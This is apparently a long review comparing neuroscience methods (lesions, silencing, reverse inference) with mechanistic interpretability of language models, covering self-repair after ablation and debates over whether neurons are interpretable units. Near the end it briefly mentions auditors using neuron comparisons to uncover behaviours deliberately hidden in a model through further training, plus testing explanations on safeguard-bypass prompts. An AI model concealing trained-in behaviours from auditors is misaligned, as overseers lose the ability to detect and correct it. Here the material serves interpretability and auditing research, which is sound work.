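| Noise | Signals drift, and an electrode may pick up several cells at once | None beyond rounding |
| Precision of interventions | Drugs spread and lesions miss, though light can reach chosen cells | Researchers can set any activation to any value |
| Exact repetition | Impossible, because the animal changes between trials | The same input gives the same activations |
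| Wiring | Complete for a few small animals, such as *C. elegans* and the fruit fly | Complete |
| Training objective | Unknown in general, though researchers choose the reward in a laboratory task | Written down by the developers |
| Training history | Partly known for laboratory animals | Public for some models, secret for others |

*Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* (2025) reports recordings from 5,596 neurons in the motor cortex of three mice over 22 sessions, or about 250 neurons per session. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons. Interventions have become more exact, and Cohen and Farhi describe pulses of light shaped to reach only the desired cells. Neuroscientists can also follow part of an animal's training. Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025), for example, tracked the same neurons while mice learned a task. For the Pythia language models, however, anyone can obtain the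 training text, its order and copies of the models saved during training.

The right-hand column does not apply to every network. Millière and Buckner point out that the developers of commercial models such as GPT-4 keep the training data and even the size of the model secret. Good access also does not guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in the microprocessor they studied and still did not recover its organisation.

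Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare cases from both fields to work out what researchers must establish to get from a recording to a mechanism. They propose one principle about measurement and five about the inferences that follow. A single study may address only some of these principles, and researchers may return to an earlier one because of later results.

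### Measurements and units

Researchers should ask how far a finding depends on the way they obtained it. For example, zebra finches sing normally after researchers destroy Nif, a small region that sends signals to the brain's song circuit. But the surgery itself stops the birds from singing for a day or two, so researchers who waited for the song to resume could not have seen any effect that ended before then.

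The choice of ablation method can also affect what researchers conclude. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, by replacing a head's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on unrelated text. For one head in a small Pythia model, zeroing its output could make the correct next word more likely even though the head had been supporting that word. A researcher who used only this method might conclude that the head was harmful.

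Researchers also have to choose the units of their explanation, which might be neurons, features, circuits or patterns across a population. Hu and colleagues want them to treat this choice as a hypothesis. Neither single neurons nor populations are the right unit in every case. In the prefrontal cortex, a decoder can still read task information from the population after researchers exclude the neurons that individually respond to it. In image-recognition networks, a neuron's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. But other researchers have found single neurons in such networks that respond to recognisable things and change the network's behaviour when manipulated.

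### Information that is present and information that is used

Decoding brain activity and probing a network have the same weakness, which is that the system may not use the information researchers can read from it. When people look at pictures, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but Hu and colleagues report that only some of this activity predicts how the viewers categorise the pictures. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy does not reliably show how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

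Evidence that information affects behavior is weaker for brains than for artificial networks, because a brain region might predict a person's choice only by receiving a copy of a signal that another region acts on. In a network, researchers can remove the information and check whether the output changes, but they must make sure they have not removed something else with it.

### Silenced regions and destroyed ones

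An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in zebra finches in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. The brain region Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, a region that researchers believe generates the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, which sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. In five other birds, they temporarily silenced Nif with a drug. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were so disordered that they resembled the babbling of young birds or the songs of adults without an HVC. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

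The results from silenced birds alone might lead someone to conclude that Nif stores the song, and those from lesioned birds alone that it has nothing to do with singing. To track what happens after Nif is lost, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. They attempted this in 11 birds and destroyed enough of Nif in four. Activity in HVC fell sharply at once and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the birds were singing normally by the second day. The timing of HVC's activity during song recovered mainly overnight, so practice is unlikely to explain this recovery.

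Otchy and colleagues concluded that HVC can produce the song by itself but is disrupted by a sudden loss of input. They simulated HVC as a chain of groups of neurons, each exciting the next, with additional input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons failed to fire and the chain often stopped early. The chain worked again when the neurons were made easier to excite. Adjusting their firing threshold, electrical resistance or connection strength had similar effects, so the simulation makes the explanation plausible but does not identify what changed in the birds.

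The researchers found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the skill, but rats that had lost their motor cortex could perform it when tested days later. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the difference did not surprise Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light. He said the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may give only partial information.

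### Attention heads that seem to have backups

Language models also seem to compensate for damage, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair. They measured it by comparing an attention head's direct effect with the effect of removing the head. The direct effect is how much the head's output adds to the score of the correct next token, before any later part of the network responds. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads across several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a head even raised the score.

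Part of the effect has a simple mathematical cause. Before a model produces its output, it divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then for a head whose output affects only this last step,

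change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling factor r is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the ablation appears to lower the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

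Calling a network's compensation for an ablation "repair" makes it sound more like the finches' recovery than it is. HVC took hours to recover, and something in the birds' brains changed. The network compensates within a single run, with no change to its weights.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to compensate were already working against the ablated part. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that together carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, they varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 it had its normal value, at 0 it did not distinguish true statements from false ones, and at −1 it had the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much later parts of the network contributed to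 the correct verdict:

contribution = b + γλ

Both b and γ are constants for each part. If b is 0 and γ is −1, the part opposes the verdict by 1 under normal conditions and contributes 0 once the signal is gone. An ordinary ablation compares only these two conditions, so a researcher could mistake the change for a backup switching on. A real backup's contribution would stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough, then start to rise. Ahmad and colleagues tested intermediate signal strengths and found that the contributions changed roughly in a straight line. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

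This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the researchers chose parts associated with words such as "true" and "false", and the straight line held only within the normal range of the signal. They also tested ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task about John and Mary, and seven fitted the same pattern. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and their varied results on ordinary text still give some reason to doubt it.

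Models of different sizes can also respond very differently to the same damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave six Pythia models sentences like the one about John and Mary and ablated heads that retrieve the correct name. They compared the models at the point where the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5. The correct name's lead over the wrong one had risen by about 0.05 in the model with 410 million parameters, but had fallen by about 0.38 in the model with 12 billion.

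One reason is that other heads in these models lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. They normally reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 in the smaller model, but only 0.2 in the larger one. When the retrieval heads stop supporting the name, the other heads suppress it less, which makes up for more of the loss in the smaller model. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would conclude that the retrieval heads were useless in the smaller model and important in the larger one, even though ablation removed the same amount of direct contribution in both.

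### From separate roles to organisation

Researchers may know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a region of the mouse's motor cortex that is active while the animal prepares a movement. In a typical experiment, a mouse receives a cue, waits, then licks left or right. During the wait, activity on both sides of the brain predicts which way it will lick.

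Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced this region on one side or both. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The table compares their results with those expected under three possible arrangements.

| Experiment | Each side keeps the plan without any exchange | The plan needs both sides at once | Each side can keep the plan and restore it in the other | Result |
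|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence one side | That side does not recover | Neither side recovers | That side recovers | It recovered |
| Silence both sides | Neither recovers | Neither recovers | Neither recovers | Neither recovered |
| Cut the connection | Both keep the plan | Both lose it | Both keep the plan | Both kept it |

Only the third arrangement fits all the results. Silencing both sides shows that nothing outside the region could quickly restore the plan, but it does not distinguish the three arrangements in the table. Permanent lesions have revealed a similar redundancy in eye movements. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods, reports that animals recover from losing either of two brain areas that control rapid eye movements, but have lasting problems if they lose both.

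Li and colleagues had tested only the two sides of one region of the mouse cortex, so their account was still incomplete. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of experiments with light-controlled neurons, describes another study in which silencing the thalamus, deep in the brain, almost entirely stopped the region's activity, and silencing the region greatly reduced activity in the thalamus. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that briefly disturbing parts of the cerebellum also abolished the region's preparatory activity. The two sides can therefore restore each other only while the wider loop through the thalamus and cerebellum is working.

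Experiments on language models include a close parallel. In three of the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, two neurons carried the true-or-false signal. When the researchers weakened only one, the other still carried part of the signal. For small changes, weakening both affected later parts of the model more than the sum of their separate effects. If the neurons worked through independent routes, the combined effect would equal that sum, so the result is evidence that they carry the signal jointly.

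Researchers can also intervene on a network in a way that resembles cutting the corpus callosum. Gupta and colleagues held the heads that responded to the damage at their normal output, so the heads could not adjust, and ran the rest of the network as usual. This made the damage worse in models of every size tested. The result shows that these heads help protect the answer, which a simple ablation could not establish.

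### What stays constant

A mechanism may depend on details that differ between individuals, between models or over time, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an explanation hold across those differences. They report that in language models, a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly consistent through training and across model sizes even as the components that carry it out change. Similarly, when researchers train several sparse autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, the individual features often differ, but the full sets can cover much the same region of activation space.

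In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large share of the inhibitory neurons in the songbird brain region HVC, which disrupted the birds' songs for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang much as they had before, but individual neurons still fired less than normal when the birds were not singing, and one rhythm in the region remained unusually strong. An explanation of the song that required either of these to be normal would be too specific.

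A higher-level description that stays constant is not necessarily the only correct one. A doctor treating a damaged brain, or an engineer compressing a model, may need to know which components are responsible for a function. Gupta and colleagues' results also show that a small model may not react to damage as a large one does, even if both use the same general method to find the name.

### From an active area to a mental process

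Neuroscientists often see that a brain area is active and want to know which mental process is occurring, which is the reverse of finding where a process happens. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls this reverse inference. In one of its examples, researchers found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when mother rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

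This reasoning would be valid if the striatum were active only during reward. Otherwise, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the area is active with and without the process:

odds after seeing activity = odds before × (rate with the process ÷ rate without it)

If a brain area is active in 80 per cent of tasks that use a process and 40 per cent of tasks that do not, seeing it active doubles the odds that a task uses the process. If the probability was 50 per cent beforehand, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability rises to 67 per cent. If it was 10 per cent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability rises to only 18 per cent.

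Poldrack applied this calculation to Broca's area, which many people associate with language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a cube of brain tissue 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19% | 8% |

Activity in Broca's area multiplies the odds that a task involves language by about 2.3, which statisticians conventionally treat as weak evidence. The figure rose to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and fell to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide, so a more precise location gives stronger evidence. Poldrack thought reverse inference could still suggest hypotheses for researchers to test in other ways, such as by measuring reaction times.

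He considered the database's list of mental processes a more basic limitation. It used broad categories such as "language", "memory" and "attention", which probably do not match how the mind is organised. A better scanner would not fix this, because researchers have to decide what the processes are before they can count how often an area is active during them.

Henson (2006) proposed a complementary method, which he called forward inference. Researchers begin with two rival theories of a mental process and look for tasks in which the theories predict different patterns of brain activity. They do not need to know what any brain area does.

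Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they label a feature. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "deception" because it is strongly active on 80 per cent of deceptive passages. If it is also active on 40 per cent of honest passages, and one passage in a hundred is deceptive, only about 2 per cent of the passages that activate it are deceptive. Even if it were active on just 1 per cent of honest passages, slightly more than half of the passages that activated it would be honest.

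This mistake is easier to correct in a network. Someone still has to decide which passages count as deceptive, but a researcher can then run thousands of deceptive and honest passages through the model and measure both rates directly, whereas Poldrack had to rely on experiments others had published.

A feature can also respond to exactly the right passages but play a different role from the one its label suggests. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 later parts because the output of each raised or lowered the score of a word meaning true or false. Under normal conditions, some of these parts had almost no effect on the verdict and others opposed it. The labels correctly described which words the parts affected, but not what the parts contributed to the answer.

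### Starting with behaviour

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that careful study of behaviour is the best source for any list of mental processes that researchers need before they can interpret brain activity. They ask whether researchers can infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the brain's parts, which they call "processors". They think neuroscientists have put too much faith in new tools for mapping and controlling neurons. Experiments with these tools can test whether a part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but researchers also need to break the behaviour down into components.

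According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists would have found the claim that neuroscience needs behavior obviously true, but neuroscientists immediately began to debate it.

The finch experiments support part of the argument. The birds with a silenced Nif still sang, so a researcher who recorded only whether they sang would have found no effect. Otchy and colleagues measured the length and structure of each syllable, and so could recognise that the songs resembled those of birds without an HVC. That resemblance suggested where to look next. But researchers had to record from the brain to learn that HVC's activity fell when it lost its input, and that some of this activity can remain abnormal after a song recovers.

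Rosas, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience*, describe the disagreement between top-down and bottom-up approaches as a clash between two research cultures. Scientists want solid answers to questions that matter, but the brain is so complex that they often have to give up some solidity for importance, or the reverse. Rosas and colleagues regard both approaches as valid and think recognising this would reduce needless conflict.

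Federico Turkheimer, who co-wrote the comment, gives examples from mental health in a separate article, *Bottom-up and top-down neuroscience* (2025). Bottom-up researchers start with genes, molecules and cells. The US National Institute of Mental Health spent more than $20 billion between 2002 and 2015 under Thomas Insel, who later acknowledged that this research had taught scientists a great deal but had not improved patients' care. Top-down researchers start with behaviour and its context. They produced the standard American manual of mental disorders, but the manual's categories overlap, and patients with similar symptoms can receive different diagnoses and treatments.

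These examples show that each approach can disappoint in the clinic. They are weaker evidence about which approach is better at finding how a mind is organised, because knowing a mechanism may not lead to a treatment, and a useful diagnosis may not correspond to any single mechanism. Turkheimer argues more generally that an experiment on a complex system supports only a partial conclusion, which may not hold in another context. In artificial networks, for example, the same damage has different effects in small and large Pythia models.

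### What full access leaves open

Full access to an artificial network removes several obstacles that neuroscientists face. Otchy and colleagues needed electrodes in 11 birds to see how one region responded to the loss of another. In an artificial network, researchers can record the response of every later part in a single extra run, and then prevent any of those parts from responding. They can also repeat the same input with a signal at many strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did. These experiments make it much easier to tell whether a part supplies information, opposes it or compensates for its loss.

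Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, because a large network has too many combinations of parts to test them all. Li and colleagues could identify the arrangement in the mouse cortex with a few experiments because they had only a few possibilities to compare. Interpretability researchers likewise need hypotheses about which parts might depend on one another.

Access to a network's training history also does not establish why a mechanism developed. Gupta and colleagues examined copies of four Pythia models saved at several stages of training. In some periods, the models' middle layers increasingly overestimated the correct name's lead while the heads that suppress that lead grew stronger. This fits the idea that the suppression develops to correct the excess, but the researchers only observed the training, so they could not rule out another cause. To test the idea, they would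 have to change something during training and see whether the suppression still developed. Developers can do that with a network, though it is expensive for a large one.

A mechanism found in a network may not exist in the brain, even if both perform the same task. Hu and colleagues treat such a mechanism as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test with independent evidence. If a language model turned out to plan a sentence by keeping two copies of the plan that can restore each other, neuroscientists would have a good reason to look for the same arrangement in people, but they would still need to test for it in human brains.

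## Reading a language model neuron by neuron

Interpretability researchers, like neuroscientists, started with single neurons. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They worked out what individual neurons respond to and then followed the connections between them. For example, a neuron that detects cars receives positive input from neurons that detect windows, mainly in the upper part of its view, and from neurons that detect wheels, mainly in the lower part.

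This account covers the parts, what each one does and how they combine, so it describes a small piece of the network's organisation. It depends on each neuron having one recognisable function, but many neurons in InceptionV1 appeared to have several. The most famous of these responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) described an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close to this, but such neurons seemed rare in large language models. The paper's explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

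Suppose a network has to keep track of three features with only two neurons. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network checks for a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
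|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network sets negative readings to zero, it recovers A perfectly when A is alone. When two features occur together, each appears at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to read, because the first neuron's activation changes for A, B and C, which may have nothing in common.

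Polysemantic neurons can occur even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In a network with two features and two neurons, for example, one neuron could hold the sum of the two features' strengths and the other the difference. Both neurons would then respond to both features. A neuron that responds to unrelated features is therefore weak evidence that the network has too few neurons for its features.

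Two results from 2023 made neurons look like a poor place to start. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

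In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the same researchers discussed training models without superposition but chose to search an existing model for features with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much more interpretable.

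Much of the field followed, but researchers were now studying a second model's approximation of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this second model can produce plausible explanations even for a random network.

### The cat and the car reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people who had reported the cat-and-car neuron, argued that the field had misread it. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that neurons are legible after all and that researchers can study them directly. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share.

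Any two kinds of picture share some shape or texture, so it is easy to find a common feature after the fact. But the V explanation can be tested against "cats or cars". If the neuron detects a V, it should respond to a plain V with no animal or vehicle in the picture, and respond less to a cat or car whose V is blurred.

Cammarata also rejects the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In *Zoom In*, a car detector appeared to pass its signal to several unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. He and Olah thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. A network uses stored information only if later neurons read it, so this is a good reason to drop the example, though it doesn't rule out superposition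 elsewhere.

In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but he reports that 99 to 100 per cent are easy to interpret in the retrained one. He attributes the original result to design faults that made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were.

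Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is the most informative part of the work because it tests superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated things together. He found instead that small networks had coarser concepts. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds.

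The result concerns one family of image networks, and older designs can produce different results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, another early image network, neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the same kinds of fault as the original InceptionV1. If so, whether neurons are the right unit depends on the network's design, and researchers have to check each design.

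Cammarata replaces superposition with an idea he calls recursive generalization. He compares a growing neuron to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The letters and the phrase might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but watching it train could show how one led to the other.

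A researcher can invent a path between almost any two triggers, but copies of the model saved during training provide a check. If the explanation is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to the full phrase. If it began responding to two triggers at the same time, with nothing linking them, that would count against the explanation.

### What the figure of 90 per cent counts

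The essay's most quoted number comes from Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model with published weights. To understand it, one needs to know that neurons in models such as Qwen and Llama are slightly more complicated than the simple kind described earlier. Each takes two weighted sums of the residual stream x and multiplies them:

a = s(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights. The function s leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether the activation a is positive or negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. For example, if the first sum is 3 and the second is −2, the neuron adds about −5.7w.

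A neuron's positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions, and Cammarata calls them its two poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He describes these audits as preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

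The contrast with 1.7 per cent in 2023 is less dramatic than it looks, because the models and the standards both differ. An explanation passed the earlier test only if it accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation, whereas Cammarata asks whether the neuron's stronger activations have one main theme.

A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 whenever the text mentions Colorado, which happens on one token in 10,000. On all other tokens, its activation fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Mentions of Colorado contribute about 0.01 to the variance (10² ÷ 10,000), and the fluctuations contribute 0.04 (0.2²). A perfect explanation of the Colorado response therefore captures only 20 per cent of the variance.

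Which standard is better depends on whether the weak activations matter to the network. They often show that a neuron responds to a broader subject than its strong activations suggest. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some neurons also seemed to have a second function because of a fault in the analysis. The tool had looked only at the preceding words, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron often responded because the next word was going to be "boat".

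Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. He included an overall score partly because early readers felt lost without one, but he advises against treating it as precise. It is best read as an informed researcher's estimate. Anyone disputing it would first need to agree with him on what makes two jobs related.

### Switching off the weak activations

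In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, co-authored by Cammarata. They considered three ways neurons could have failed as units of explanation: single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, each might respond to a range of inputs that no short description covers, or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

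The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each of its layers are divided into blocks called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. For every token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent.

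Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss starts at 2, a 2.9 per cent rise takes it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. That is a small change for such a large ablation, which supports the decision to focus on strong activations.

An average can hide rare failures, however. If the ablation ruined a skill that the model needs for one token in 1,000, and the loss on those tokens rose from 2 to 10, the overall loss would rise by only 0.4 per cent. Researchers worried about rare, dangerous behaviour would want to know how the ablated model performs on the relevant tasks.

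The finding also depends on which neurons are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the model's shared expert, which works on every token. When it is included, the same procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 per cent of them to stay within the same loss.

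inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they need still goes up:

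| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even when only a small percentage of a network's parts are active, there can be far too many for a person to follow. At five seconds per label, reading the labels of all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take more than 16 days without a break.

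Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because the router sends each expert similar tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

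Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders. They had also built an automated method that uses gradients to trace circuits from neuron to neuron. Their comparison is in one way more useful than a rise in loss, because it compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, the tool that had replaced them.

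### Predicting a neuron from its description

Low loss after an ablation shows which activations matter, but not what they mean. To find out, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron on each occasion and which later parts used its output. They grouped similar occasions into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. For example, one neuron mainly about Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

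Function is a better guide than word meaning to what counts as one job for a neuron. Two triggers belong together if the same earlier neurons produce the response to both and the same later neurons use it, even if a person would not group them.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described each one in ordinary language. The researchers tested the descriptions by giving them to a separate model, with three main results.

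| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95 per cent correct | Random text |
| Estimate its activation token by token | Recovers 73 per cent of the damage from ablating it | The most damage that could be restored |
| Write text that makes it fire | Stronger firing than in any existing example | A collection of 10 billion tokens |

Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. A passage about Colorado differs from a random passage in many ways, so even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would often be enough to tell them apart. A harder test would use similar passages that don't activate the neuron, such as passages about Utah or even some that mention Colorado.

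The simulation test is stricter because it requires the right strength at the right token. Researchers ablate the neuron and record how much the loss rises, then replace its activation with the value predicted from the description. In outline,

share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with simulation) ÷ (loss after ablation − lowest loss attainable)

If ablation raises the loss on some passages from 2.01 to 2.05, and the simulated neuron brings it back to about 2.021, the description has recovered 73 per cent of the increase. This result applies only where the neuron is strongly active, and its significance depends on how well a cruder substitute would do. Giving the neuron its usual strong value on every token in those passages might repair part of the damage without any understanding of what the neuron does.

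The writing test is probably the hardest to pass with a wrong description. If a researcher thinks a neuron responds to cats and cars when it really responds to V shapes, new pictures of cats and cars are unlikely to activate it more strongly than every existing example. But passing the test confirms the description only at the top of the neuron's activation range.

All three tests also depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. The author also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This baseline is demanding, because someone who has already seen "Colorado" in the prompt learns little more about the model's next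 word from being told that a neuron responds to Colorado.

### What neurons write

A neuron's role includes both what triggers it and how it changes the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these changes in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came out of work for Anthropic's fellows programme. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates internal vectors into words, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

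They tested three objections to studying neurons. The first is that a neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

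Across the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. How many unrelated things activate a neuron is a separate question. A neuron always adds the same vector w, scaled or reversed, so its output can vary much less than its triggers can. The result shows that w usually has a readable meaning, which was not guaranteed. It does not show that the neuron plays the same part in every computation, since the word "John" may complete one answer and help to exclude another.

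The second objection is that each layer may represent concepts in its own way, so a label from one layer would not carry over to the next. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers can therefore use the same terms to describe what an early neuron sends and what a late one receives.

The third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, turned out to be correct. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact about a saint, for example, might depend on neurons for Christianity, authorship and first names, each of which a researcher could read.

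*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with tools that require extra training. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The researchers also compared each neuron in a further-trained model with its counterpart in the original model, which helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden through that training.

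These comparisons are stronger than a comparison with random text because they test whether neurons do better than another method at the same task. In the detection and steering experiments, the researchers also started with something they wanted to detect or change, then looked for neurons that matched it. This makes the experiments top-down in this report's terms, even though the units they study are the smallest parts of the network.

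### From legible neurons to an organisation

The most prominent objections to Cammarata's essay concern how much follows from it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work.

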